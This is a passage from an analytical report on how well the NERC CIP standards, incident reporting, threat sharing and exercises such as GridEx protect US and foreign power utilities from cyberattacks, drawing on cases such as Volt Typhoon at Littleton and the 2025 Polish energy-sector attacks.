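Accounts differ on who found the hackers. TechRadar credits Dragos, which had put sensors on Littleton's OT network that August under a government-funded program. Lawler told the American Public Power Association that he learned of the break-in when the FBI called in November, and that the sensors then helped confirm where the hackers had been. Dragos says the discovery made Littleton speed up an installation still in progress. The FBI's call therefore seems to have prompted action, even though sensors were already in place.

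It is also unclear how close the hackers came to controlling equipment. Dragos found them moving between machines near the OT systems and says they were collecting data about those systems. Lawler said they had reached servers but nothing related to the substation or engineering. According to a summary on MITRE's *Dark Reading* page, the separation between Littleton's networks kept the hackers out of OT. But the American Public Power Association describes a "flat" network in which an administrator's login gave access to everything. Dragos also lists mixed office and OT traffic among Littleton's problems, so the networks were probably only partly separated at best.

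Littleton owns no generation or transmission and is not part of the Bulk Electric System, so no CIP auditor would have inspected the firewall. CIP-007 would have required a larger utility to patch it only if it protected a high- or medium-impact system, not an ordinary office network.

If the patching rule had applied, it might have come slightly too late. The rule can allow about 70 days to install a fix, so the deadline for one released in December 2022 would have fallen between February 9 and March 11, 2023. The hackers arrived in February, so patching on the last permitted day might have kept them out, or it might have happened after they were inside, when they could have kept using any logins they had already stolen. Stronger login checks and better separation between networks would have offered some protection either way.

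After the discovery, federal investigators asked Littleton to leave the flaw open for about another month so they could watch the hackers. The utility agreed, and the hackers were gone a week before Christmas. Littleton then rebuilt its network, and government testers spent three weeks trying to break in, a test that no CIP standard would have required.

The FBI told Lawler that Littleton was one of about 200 victims. The American Public Power Association calls the victims "critical infrastructure entities", while Lyons calls them utilities, which would mean that many more of them were power companies. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* reports that no other hacked utility would speak to 60 Minutes. Most of what the public knows about Volt Typhoon in the power industry therefore comes from one small utility with an unusually frank manager. A regulated utility would have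 more reason to stay quiet, because describing how hackers got in could reveal a violation.

Later disclosures contain less detail. In August 2026, US authorities took down hacking tools belonging to another Chinese group, QTFY. The Record lists unnamed power companies among the group's victims, although Cybersecurity Dive says only that the group targeted them. In December 2026, *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* (Geller, 2026) reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had warned of a new campaign against the energy sector by a group called CyberAv3ngers. Experts had already linked the group to attacks on American water utilities. Neither disclosure reveals whether the hackers reached systems that the CIP standards cover.

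### Attacks abroad

None of these American cases caused a blackout, but hackers have cut power in Ukraine twice. On December 23, 2015, they opened circuit breakers at three distribution companies, leaving about 225,000 customers without electricity for several hours. They also disabled communication devices at substations, so crews had to restore power by hand. The hackers had broken in months earlier with deceptive emails and stolen staff logins, which they used to connect through the companies' remote access. That access required only a password. CIP-005's rule on remote logins directly addresses password-only access, but most of the equivalent American equipment would be local distribution, which the standards exclude.

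On December 17, 2016, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour by attacking a 330 kV transmission substation. Their software sent commands to circuit breakers using the grid's protocols. An American substation of that size could be rated medium impact under the CIP standards, depending on the lines connected to it. Patching would not have stopped valid commands, but monitoring inside the network might have revealed that they came from the wrong machine. US prosecutors have charged Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid.

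Hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on December 29, 2025, during cold, snowy weather. They wrecked controllers at the substations that connect the farms to the grid, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. The farms kept generating electricity, but the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. The firewall at every site accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. Many devices still had the manufacturer's default passwords, and companies in the industry often reuse logins at several sites.

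The CIP standards forbid both weaknesses in medium-impact systems that staff can access remotely, but most American farms of this kind would be rated low-impact or fall outside the standards. The next low-impact standard will require utilities to verify remote users' identities, though a password alone may be enough to comply.

The Polish attack is also an example of the danger FERC had warned about, hackers striking many small sites at once. Its potential effect was smaller than some officials suggested. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* said 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska calculated that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. That calculation does not cover a heat and power plant that the hackers attacked the same day, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

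At that plant, the hackers again used remote logins protected only by passwords. They tried to erase data across the company's computers, but its security software blocked them. The same software had detected a probable theft of passwords months earlier, during a first wave of suspicious activity between March and July. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same hackers were behind both waves. If they were, the company failed to keep them out despite a warning months before the attack.

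The hackers also attacked a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs what happened:

1. The hackers entered a wind farm's network through its firewall.
2. From there, they reached a private cellular network that a distribution company used to communicate with energy sites.
3. The network let any connected device contact any other, so they could reach a controller at the heat plant, which still had its default password.
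4. They explored the plant's network for about a week. On December 29, 11 days after getting in, they stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

Staff restored the plant quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. But contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the plant at first blamed them for the shutdown. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks, and it needed more than three months to trace the attackers' route. Investigators could do so because one router's event log had survived a factory reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

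An American audit could miss the same route. The wind farm and the heat plant had no business relationship, so neither would have listed the other as a supplier, and CIP-002 exempts communication links between separate security perimeters. The CIP standards would still have required the heat plant to limit traffic into its own site, even if it were rated low impact. An auditor could have found the problem by asking what else could reach the controller over the cellular network.

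In July 2026, the UK and the EU attributed the Polish attack to FSB Centre 16, the unit behind Dragonfly. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the security companies ESET and Dragos had earlier attributed it to a different group. If the governments are right, a unit that spent years gaining access to energy companies has since begun destroying equipment.

Townsend reported in August 2026 (*Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*) that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days. The case raised concern about similar attacks on Britain's many small energy sites.

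### The cases compared

For the foreign cases, the second column gives the rating that similar American equipment would probably have.

| Case | CIP coverage | Way in | Time inside | Who noticed | Would a CIP requirement have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly at Wolf Creek | None; office network of a nuclear plant operator | Deceptive email | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| SolarWinds | Mixed; ratings not published | Tainted update | Up to nine months | An outside security company | Firewall rules, perhaps; patching, no |
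| Littleton | None; local distribution | Unpatched firewall | About 300 days | Probably the FBI | Login checks, probably; patching, perhaps too late |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Mostly none; local distribution | Deceptive email, then stolen logins | At least six months | Operators, during the attack | Login checks, probably |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Possibly medium | Unclear | Probably months | Operators, during the attack | Internal monitoring, perhaps |
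| Polish wind and solar farms | Low or none | Password-only remote login | At least three weeks at some sites | Probably grid operators, on losing contact | Medium-impact rules, probably; low-impact rules, much less |
| Large Polish heat plant | Probably low | Password-only remote login | Up to nine months | Security software | Medium-impact login checks, probably |
| Small Polish heat plant | Low or none | Shared cellular network and a default password | 11 days | Staff, who blamed contractors | Limits on traffic into the site, perhaps |

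### Why so many known victims were lightly regulated

No case in the table involves hackers taking control of an American system known to be rated high or medium impact. The CIP rules may be part of the reason. Password-only logins, default passwords and poorly separated networks helped the hackers at Littleton or in Poland. The stricter CIP requirements address all of these weaknesses, so a utility that met them would have been harder to enter by the same routes.

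Most operational technology lies outside the high- and medium-impact tiers, so lightly regulated utilities would make up most of the victims even if the rules did nothing. Suppose 1,000 utilities are lightly regulated, 100 have to meet the stricter rules, and hackers break into 5% of each group. The victims would be 50 lightly regulated utilities and five strictly regulated ones. To credit the rules, investigators would need to find that hackers broke into a smaller share of the strictly regulated utilities.

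Hackers may also prefer easy targets. Lawler's best explanation for the attack on Littleton was that "we had a hole and they found it". According to Lawfare, QTFY kept nearly a decade of internet scans, which it could search for vulnerable devices whenever someone discovered a new flaw. But Robert M. Lee of Dragos told reporters that Volt Typhoon's targets were strategic and "not a spray and pray" (Fortune, 2024). Both accounts can be true if the group decides which industries matter and then enters whichever companies it can. In that case, strict rules would protect the utilities that follow them but send hackers to neighboring utilities, some of which may share a contractor or a network with the protected ones.

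The most worrying possibility is that hackers are inside strictly regulated systems and nobody has noticed or disclosed it. Hackers stayed in Littleton's systems for about 300 days, and the small Polish plant mistook sabotage for a contractor's error. Volt Typhoon is hard to detect because it uses stolen logins and avoids malicious software. CBS News reported that Chinese hackers had been in some American networks for at least five years. Larger utilities usually have more security staff, which should make an intrusion easier to find, but they also have far more traffic that can hide one.

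The existing evidence fits the idea that hackers prefer easy targets better than the idea that the rules protect utilities well, but it cannot rule out hidden intrusions. The FBI could help narrow the possibilities by counting the power companies on its list of about 200 victims and sorting them by the highest CIP rating of any system they own. It could then publish the share of each group that hackers entered, without naming any company. A fair comparison would include only companies that had the same vulnerable firewall exposed to the internet. If the strictly regulated companies had patched sooner and suffered fewer break-ins, that would be stronger evidence that the rules work.

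Records of failed attacks would help show whether the rules protect strictly regulated utilities or Volt Typhoon has little interest in them. If the rules work, these utilities should have logs of the group trying and failing to get through their firewalls. If the group prefers easier targets, there should be few serious attempts. Utilities may have deleted the older logs, since CIP-007 requires them to keep logs for only 90 days.

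Federal teams could look for hidden intrusions by searching the high- and medium-impact networks of randomly chosen utilities, including those that see no sign of trouble. A few clean searches would prove little. If hackers were in 5% of those networks, teams that searched 20 would have about a 36% chance of finding no hackers, even if they never missed an intrusion. Searching 60 would reduce that chance to about 5%.

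Utilities will do a similar search of their own systems when the first deadline for internal monitoring arrives in October 2028. If many find hackers who have been there for years, it will mean that the strictly regulated systems had few reported intrusions partly because intrusions went undetected. If they find almost none, the result will be reassuring only where the monitoring can detect hackers who got in before it was installed.

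## What the low number of reported incidents shows

NERC told FERC that it had received one report of a qualifying cyber incident for 2025, the fewest in any year on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). The low count could mean that utilities keep hackers out, that they don't notice intrusions, or that they don't have to report them.

### What utilities have to report

CIP-008 sets the reporting rules for high- and medium-impact systems. In *Four Years In*, Patrick Miller of the consultancy Ampyx Cyber lays out the two definitions behind them. A "Cyber Security Incident" is a malicious act or suspicious event that does one of the following, or attempts to:

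- compromise the electronic or physical perimeter around a high- or medium-impact system, or the computers that control and monitor electronic access to it;
- disrupt the operation of a BES Cyber System.

A cyber security incident is a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident" if it compromises or disrupts an electronic perimeter, an access-control system or a BES Cyber System that the grid relies on. The name is misleading because utilities must also report some failed attempts.

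A utility has one hour to report a Reportable incident and until the end of the next day to report an attempt. Both deadlines run from when the utility decides what the event was, so an intruder could spend a year in the network without the utility missing either one. The reports go to the E-ISAC, NERC's threat-sharing center, and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. ReliabilityFirst reminded utilities in *Technical Talk with RF* (2026) that reports of power disturbances also go to the Regional Entity. FERC receives only an anonymized yearly summary.

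Each utility also writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. Suppose someone tries 20 wrong passwords on a remote-access system. That may count as an attempt to break in under one utility's plan, but under another's only if there are signs that the person got past the firewall. Only the first utility would have to file a report.

Volt Typhoon's break-in at Littleton would not have counted at all, because that utility is not part of the Bulk Electric System.

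### Why FERC widened the rule

Before 2021, utilities had to report an incident only if it had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks". If an intruder had taken over the firewall guarding a control center but had not yet interfered with the center's work, the utility did not have to report it. Utilities reported no incidents in 2015 or 2016, and NERC warned that this did not prove the risk was low.

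In Order 848, *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), FERC told NERC to add compromises and attempted compromises of the perimeter and its access-control systems to the reporting requirements, since these can give an intruder a path to the equipment behind them. FERC wanted each report to describe the method of attack, how far the intruder got and, where possible, the effect on operations. It thought the extra work would be reasonable because CIP-007 already required utilities to log failed logins.

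NERC and others had suggested collecting the information through a standing data request, which would have been easier to change. FERC chose a mandatory standard partly because it could audit and enforce one.

The new rule took effect on January 1, 2021. Utilities filed two reports that year, eight in 2022, and three each in 2023 and 2024, according to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025). All 16 reports described attempts rather than Reportable incidents.

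The three reports from 2024 were fairly ordinary:

- One utility received 20 alerts about failed logins to a medium-impact system. They came from addresses in Wyoming and Florida but used the same username.
- Another saw two waves of password guessing against its remote-access service, about a month apart. The second locked about 20 users out of their accounts and strained the help desk.
- At a third, someone at a foreign address tried to scan the control network before the firewall blocked the connection.

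Miller noticed that the first account did not explain how the attacker had reached the system. Utilities usually place that kind of system well behind their outer defenses.

The drop from three reports to one in 2025 means little by itself. If utilities file an average of three reports a year, about 20% of years will have one or none by chance alone.

### Other federal reports

The Department of Energy collects its own reports on Form OE-417, which covers power disturbances from many causes, including storms and equipment failures. In Control Global's *NERC Cyber Security Incident Reporting Is Obscuring The Truth*, Joe Weiss asked how both these reports and the ones utilities sent NERC could be true. Utilities had sent NERC eight cyber reports, none of which described a problem on a control center's main operating network. The department's forms listed 35 cases in which a staffed control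 center had completely lost its ability to monitor or control the grid for at least 30 minutes.

The low number of reported incidents and the 35 failures can both be accurate because CIP-008 covers only malicious or suspicious events, and a control center can also lose its view of the grid after a bad software update or a broken communications link. The 35 failures are therefore poor evidence of 35 hidden attacks. They would still be a good place to look for one, since staff at the small Polish heat plant first blamed contractors for what turned out to be sabotage. Investigators could check a sample of the 35 cases to see whether each utility had ruled out an attack or simply assumed there wasn't one.

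A third reporting system is planned under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which calls for a rule requiring companies in energy, water, finance and other sectors to report incidents to CISA. CISA had postponed the final rule until May 2026, according to Fortress Information Security's *Key Risks You Can’t Ignore*. The rule was still a proposal at the start of October, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). The proposal would give companies between 24 and 72 hours to report, depending on the type of incident.

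Electric, gas, oil and water groups told CISA in June 2026 that one incident can require several reports, each with its own deadline and definition. The Government Accountability Office listed 19 federal cybersecurity regulations for the energy sector. Of these, only CIP-008 and Form OE-417 require incident reports, and utilities can already use Form OE-417 for both. Sharing a form saves work, but incident counts will stay hard to compare while the definitions differ.

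### What a clean record can prove

Suppose 100 utilities each go a year without reporting an intrusion. If each had a 3% chance of an intrusion that year, the chance that all 100 would avoid one would be 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5%. A higher rate would make the clean record even less likely, so the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3%.

That calculation assumes that utilities notice and report every intrusion. If they notice and report only one in ten, a true rate of 30% would produce reports at a rate of 3%, so the upper limit on the true rate rises to about 30%.

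The same method applies to the actual record. FERC expects about 400 organizations to need internal monitoring. If the rule covered that many from 2021 through 2024, together they went about 1,600 utility-years without a Reportable incident.

| Share of intrusions noticed and reported | Upper limit after 100 clean utility-years | Upper limit after 1,600 clean utility-years | Intrusions per year among 400 utilities, at the second limit |
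|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 0.2% | Fewer than 1 |
| One in 10 | 30% | 2% | About 8 |
| One in 100 | No useful limit | 19% | About 75 |

More years with so few reported incidents would lower these limits but would not show which row is correct. Determining that requires measuring how many intrusions utilities notice and report.

The table also assumes that every utility faces the same risk, that intrusions happen independently, and that all are equally likely to be detected. None of these assumptions is quite true. Hackers often use one flaw to enter many companies, and utilities share suppliers. The assumption about detection matters most for state intruders, who try harder to hide than ordinary criminals. Utilities might notice half of all criminal break-ins and hardly any by a foreign government.

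### Five explanations

Several things could keep the count low, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What investigators should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Defenses work | Logs of many blocked attacks, and no hidden intruders when outside teams search |
| Utilities set a high bar for an "attempt" | Many unreported events much like the reported ones, and a jump in reports once NERC sets a minimum |
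| Utilities fail to notice intruders | Old intrusions that come to light when new monitoring starts, or when outsiders such as the FBI call |
| Utilities fear the regulator | More openness in channels with no link to enforcement, especially about break-ins that would reveal a violation |
| Intruders lie low | Long stays with stolen logins and little activity, followed by a burst of incidents during a crisis |

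The high bar for reporting is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Password guessing against remote-access services is common, so it is unlikely that only a few other utilities saw something like the 2024 events. After the rule widened, NERC surveyed about 30 organizations to learn why the number of reports had barely changed. The *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022) found that most had trained staff and advanced detection tools, but that the standard let them define an attempt subjectively. A NERC official explained in NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2023) that the organizations were generally looking for events that got through the perimeter.

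Barry Kuehnle of FERC's staff told NERC's drafting team in April 2023 that on some audits he had seen definitions written so that no attempt would ever meet them. Utilities had also differed on whether to count events similar to SolarWinds as attempts. In May 2025, NERC's compliance staff were still concerned that utilities left out attempts in which they saw no effect on operations. A failed attempt usually has no effect, so leaving out attempts for this reason defeats the purpose of Order 848.

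Sharon Koller of American Transmission Company, a member of the drafting team, asked whether the low count might mean that the industry was more secure than people realized, since events rarely amount to an attempt when a utility has set up its systems correctly. This is partly plausible, because a well-placed firewall stops most scans before they reach a control system, and nobody would benefit from a report on each one. But a well-defended utility should still be able to show what it blocked, and a definition that excludes every attempt would produce the same low count at a poorly defended utility.

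A high reporting threshold explains the lack of reported attempts much better than the absence of Reportable incidents. Utilities have less room for interpretation once they know that someone has taken over a firewall or a login server. More plausible explanations for the lack of reported break-ins are good defenses, poor detection, intruders who stay quiet, or fear of reporting.

Miller says some organizations tell the E-ISAC only what the rules require because they worry about compliance investigations and leaks. This worry probably suppresses voluntary reports more than mandatory ones. It could still affect a mandatory report if an engineer has to decide whether odd traffic was an intrusion and knows an auditor may later ask how the intruder got in.

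It is hard to tell whether intrusions go unnoticed because detection is poor or because intruders are quiet, since a patient intruder is harder to detect. Bryan Yoch of the utility Ameren told NERC's drafting team that an adversary inside the network would go "low and slow" to avoid notice. For example, an alarm that goes off after five failed logins would not catch an intruder who already has the right password.

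NERC is revising the definition, although some practitioners doubt that anyone can define an attempt without knowing the intruder's intent. NERC's *Standard Authorization Request (SAR)* (2022), which started the project, called for a minimum threshold. Many utilities objected, and the version NERC accepted in July 2023 called only for "clarity". In its *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), NERC expected to finish drafting by December 2026. The text will then need an industry vote and FERC's approval. If the new definition leads to more reports, the initial increase will be due more to the change in definition than to any change in the threat.

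### Measuring security more directly

Outside testers could find the missing number in the table by placing a harmless program or user account inside a utility's network and timing how long the security staff took to notice it. A few senior managers would consent to the test, but the security staff would not know about it.

Suppose testers did this at 30 randomly chosen utilities, and staff at 12 of them noticed within a month. The estimated detection rate would be 40%, and the true rate would probably be between roughly 25% and 60%. Even at 25%, the clean record from 2021 through 2024 would suggest at most about three intrusions a year among the 400 utilities, provided that utilities report whatever they notice. The testers could check whether they do by asking staff, before revealing the test, to show how they would classify the event. The estimate would hold only for real intruders who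 behave like the planted ones, so the testers would have to use logins that appear stolen and move slowly.

Planted intruders test detection but not the outer defenses. Independent testers could test those by trying to break in from outside, as government testers did at Littleton. They would have the same amount of time at each utility. Without naming the utilities, a regulator could then publish, for example, how many out of 20 had a system that can operate equipment that testers were able to reach. The regulator would need to choose the utilities at random, because the ones that volunteer are likely to be the most confident. It would also need teams of similar skill each year, because a better team could make it look as if the industry had become less secure.

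Measuring how long a utility takes to restore service is useful even if nobody can predict how an attacker will get in. Staff could rebuild a control center's main server from backups on spare equipment and record how long it takes. Utilities already have to test their recovery plans under CIP-009, so recording the time would add little work. The test should include a case in which the newest backups are unusable, since an intruder who has been inside the network for months may have tampered with them.

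Figures from other industrial companies suggest that recovery deserves more attention. SANS reports that companies detected 49% of incidents in industrial control systems within 24 hours, but that nearly one in five took more than a month to fix. The detection figure is probably too high, because it leaves out intrusions that nobody has found. Recovery times are less affected, since a company usually knows whether its systems are working again.

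## Exercises and threat sharing outside the audits

Utilities also prepare for attacks through programs that carry no penalties. They share warnings through the E-ISAC, NERC's threat-sharing center, and every two years they rehearse a large attack in an exercise called GridEx. Supporters think these programs can do what audits can't, because a warning can go out within hours and people may speak more openly if they aren't afraid of being fined.

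### What the E-ISAC receives and sends

The E-ISAC dates from 1999, when NERC's reliability rules were still voluntary. In *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025), the E-ISAC's chief executive told Congress that the center had more than 1,900 member and partner organizations and that its members accounted for over 85% of North America's electricity meters.

Members can send the center anything suspicious, such as a phishing email, an unexplained login or a drone over a substation. E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) encourages them to report early, even with incomplete details, and says they can post anonymously. Analysts compare the reports and send back warnings and advice. An automated feed can load the technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address, directly into a utility's security software.

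Sharing threat information is much faster than writing a standard. The E-ISAC can often send an urgent bulletin or hold an industry-wide call within hours of a major incident, while utilities have until 2031 to comply fully with the monitoring rules that followed SolarWinds. NERC can also issue formal alerts that recommend fixes. For some alerts, it can require utilities to report their progress on the fixes, but an alert does not make them mandatory.

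The center can also help with equipment that the CIP standards don't cover. One of its services searches public databases of internet-connected devices for members' devices with outdated software or insecure settings. Such a search might have found the unpatched firewall at Littleton.

Electricity customers pay for most of this through the charges that fund NERC. Energy Central's *NERC's role in public-private security collaboration can deter utilities from sharing information* puts the cost at $38 million. It argues that utilities should instead use a center that serves state and local governments, so that they can share information with other kinds of infrastructure.

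### Whether utilities trust the separation from enforcement

An engineer who warns other utilities that hackers got in through an unpatched server is also disclosing a violation if the patch was overdue. NERC's code of conduct forbids E-ISAC staff to pass on information about possible violations and forbids compliance staff to seek it from them. NERC told Utility Dive that the two groups also work separately, with a firewall between their networks.

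A report by CSC 2.0, the successor to a commission that Congress set up to study cyber policy, concluded that NERC's role may discourage sharing. The report, covered by Utility Dive, called this "an obstacle without an obvious solution". The E-ISAC would probably lose funding and important relationships if it were moved out of NERC. The finding about sharing fits consultant Patrick Miller's observation that some organizations tell the E-ISAC only what the rules require.

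Some of this caution is reasonable. The code restrains NERC's staff, but the utility still has its own record of the overdue patch, and an auditor could find it during a normal audit. What utilities share can also lead to new rules. Ball told Congress that general insights from the E-ISAC can help improve the standards. NERC has had to reassure FERC that the center protects utilities' confidentiality when it shares information for that purpose, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*. Ball is also a senior vice president of NERC, so the separation between the center and the rest of NERC does not extend to top leadership.

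The satisfied members quoted in the E-ISAC's guide mostly praise the information and help they receive, which is little evidence of how much they disclose. A better measure would be the share of hacked utilities that reported the breach to the E-ISAC before anyone required them to. The FBI's list of Volt Typhoon victims would be a good first sample.

### Sensors and classified intelligence

A utility can't share news of an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which the E-ISAC manages in partnership with the Department of Energy, partly solves this problem:

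1. A participating utility installs a device that collects data about traffic on its IT network.
2. Analysts, including some at the department's national laboratories, search the data for signs of hacking groups. They can draw on classified intelligence.
3. They warn the utility and help it interpret what they found.
4. The E-ISAC shares the signs of attack with members that are not in the program.

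Ball testified that the participants serve more than 90% of US electricity customers. The share of utilities taking part could be lower, because a fairly small number of large companies serve most customers. Participants pay a fee, but the E-ISAC's guide does not list it. Federal funding of about $3 million a year has helped smaller utilities, mostly cooperatives and municipal ones, join.

In the best published result, CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon to participants and the department in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA described the group publicly. An audit of a utility's own records could not have provided that warning. But Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021, more than a year before CRISP began reporting on it.

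Threat intelligence helps a utility only if the utility receives it and has someone to act on it. The hackers entered Littleton in February 2023, four months after CRISP's first reports. Those reports may not have mentioned the flaw in Littleton's firewall, or may never have reached the utility. In August, three months after the public warning, its contractor still hadn't installed the fix.

The Volt Typhoon case is also a single success, described by an official who was asking Congress to fund the program. Ball did not say how many intrusions CRISP had caught or missed. The department could measure how often CRISP catches intrusions by having testers imitate a known hacking group at several participating utilities and checking whether the analysts noticed. Even good results would apply only to IT networks. CRISP might catch an intruder on the way to the control systems, but its sensors would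 not detect a false command sent from one device to another inside a substation.

### A law that keeps expiring

Companies may worry about being sued for sharing details of an attack. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them limited protection from liability when they share threat information with each other or the government. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported in late November that the law was due to expire again on December 11, 2026.

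Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections in the cyber threat-sharing law extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

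The E-ISAC is a private body and can operate without the law. Ball told Congress that the law's expiry had "no immediate negative consequences" for the center, although the law encourages companies to share. Repeated lapses are more likely to cause delays. A utility's lawyers may want to review each report if they don't know whether the protection will exist next month, and speed is one of sharing's main advantages over regulation.

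### How GridEx works

GridEx has two parts. In the operators' exercise, called "distributed play", staff take part from their own workplaces for two days. The E-ISAC's planning team writes a master scenario, and planners at each organization adapt it to their own equipment. Staff receive a timed series of messages, called "injects", about simulated events, such as a substation that has stopped responding or a reporter asking about an outage. They work through their response plans and send simulated messages to other organizations. According to SANS, a control group in the Washington area manages the exercise and gathers lessons.

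In the executives' session, industry leaders and senior officials discuss problems that no control-room operator could settle, such as how to pay for power if energy markets stop working for weeks, or what help the government can offer.

GridEx VIII took place on November 18 and 19, 2025, and the executives met the next day. The American Public Power Association reported that more than 370 organizations took part, up 48% from 2023. For small utilities, the E-ISAC had added a shortened version called "GridEx-in-a-Box" and a ready-made slide deck for group discussion.

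In one scenario, several drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear plant and a transformer station. Participants found that government agencies gave different guidance on which drone-detection tools utilities could legally use. A NERC spokesperson told Utility Dive that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". NERC's report, released in March 2026, recommended that the US and Canadian governments work with the industry to identify legal technology, clarify their guidance and explain what help they would give during an attack.

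The GridEx exercise showed that utilities lacked the legal power to stop an attack they could see coming. An audit probably wouldn't have found this, because no utility had broken a rule. But NERC can't order two national governments to act. A US defense law signed in December 2025 expanded the powers of state and local police against drones, but GridEx probably had little to do with it, since the law was signed only a month after the exercise and before NERC's report.

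### What happened to earlier recommendations

The clearest success followed a recommendation in earlier reports to involve more small and Canadian utilities in GridEx itself. In 2025, participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose 70%, and Canadian participation also increased, Ball told SecurityWeek. The E-ISAC could carry out most of this recommendation on its own.

Progress on emergency communications is harder to judge. After GridEx VII in 2023, the E-ISAC recommended finding ways to keep voice and data links working in a crisis. The executives met again the following March and agreed on the recommendations, and the E-ISAC began an action plan. Daily Energy Insider reported that Manny Cancel, the E-ISAC's chief executive at the time, told reporters the lessons were useless unless people acted on them. By late 2025, the E-ISAC and its partners had reviewed the industry's emergency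 procedures and developed tools and further recommendations. Yet one aim of GridEx VIII was still to document the state of communications technology, so much of the work had apparently not gone beyond planning.

Utilities have also used GridEx to practice cyber mutual assistance, in which they help each other with staff and equipment after an attack. Security Magazine reported that they activated that program during GridEx V. The E-ISAC could make progress easier to check by publishing each recommendation with the responsible organization, deadline and current status.

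### What the exercise leaves untested

GridEx assumes an attack has already happened, so it can't show whether a utility's firewall would have stopped it. It also tells staff about events they might miss in real life. At the small Polish heat plant, staff saw the turbine stop and blamed contractors. An exercise message announcing malicious software on the turbine's controller would have skipped the diagnosis they got wrong. A harder exercise would give staff only the raw readings and let them work out the cause.

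Participation is voluntary, and the utilities with the weakest security may be the least likely to have staff to spare. The 370 participants equal about a quarter of the 1,492 registered entities that FERC counted in the United States. The share of those entities that took part could be lower, because the participants include government agencies and Canadian utilities, or higher, because one parent company may have taken part on behalf of several registered entities.

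The main argument for keeping GridEx separate from enforcement is that it lets participants admit confusion. An operator who doesn't know whom to call can say so, and the utility can fix its contact list. Fear of penalties can prevent that kind of learning, as with the canceled exercise described in Marlene Ladendorff's thesis.

Exercises held outside the audits can still help utilities comply with the standards. Graham (2025), the security and compliance chief at a large electric cooperative, points out in *GridEx VIII* that taking part can help utilities meet the requirements to test their incident response plans every 15 months under CIP-008 and every 36 months under CIP-003. Graham adds that utilities using GridEx-in-a-Box can choose only the injects (simulated events) most relevant to them. That makes the exercise practical for a small staff, but a utility could also choose events it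 already knows how to handle and file the result as evidence of compliance.

If a utility uses an exercise as its CIP-008 test, it has 90 days to record what it learned and update its plan, and an auditor can check whether it did. But the utility decides what counts as a lesson, and the standard allows it to record that there were none.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Congress chose a more demanding test for nuclear plants. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made the grid standards mandatory, also requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold mock attacks at these plants at least once every three years. A trained team with laser weapons tries to get past the guards and reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor's fuel. Inspectors watch, and the plant must correct any serious weakness they find.

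Utilities can decline to take part in GridEx, but a nuclear plant can't decline its mock attack, and it can't pass on good paperwork alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines in advance the kind of attackers a plant must be able to defeat, which it calls the "design basis threat". The E-ISAC has taught a similar planning method in more than 25 physical security workshops since 2017, but attendance is voluntary and no mock attack team checks the results.

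The nuclear tests have limits too. Plant staff know when the mock attack is coming, so that armed guards don't mistake it for a real one, and the tests therefore show the guards at their most alert. A plant that passes has defeated only the force the commission specified, and a foreign government might send a stronger one. In 2004, a company that guarded many of the plants also supplied the mock attackers, and the 2005 act required the commission to limit such conflicts of interest.

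In a version of the nuclear plant tests for utilities, testers could try to reach a computer that can open circuit breakers, then stop before sending a command. Cost would be a serious problem. Testing about 55 nuclear plants every three years takes about 18 tests a year. Testing the roughly 400 organizations that need internal monitoring on the same schedule would take more than 130. Regulators could instead test a smaller number chosen at random each year, which would still give every utility a reason to prepare.

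Regulators would also have to decide what happens to a utility that fails a test. If regulators fined a utility every time testers broke in, utilities would fight for easy tests and tight limits on the testers. It would be better to require repairs and a second test, and to fine only the utilities that don't make the repairs.

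## Whether compliance work takes effort away from security

Any new test would add to the work utilities already do for auditors, and many practitioners think they do too much of it. Critics of the CIP standards often run three claims together:

- Compliance costs a lot.
- It displaces security work that would do more good.
- Utilities would be more secure without the standards.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A utility might spend heavily on compliance with money it would not otherwise have spent on security. It might also neglect a serious threat to meet a deadline and still be safer than it would be without the rules.

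### What practitioners say

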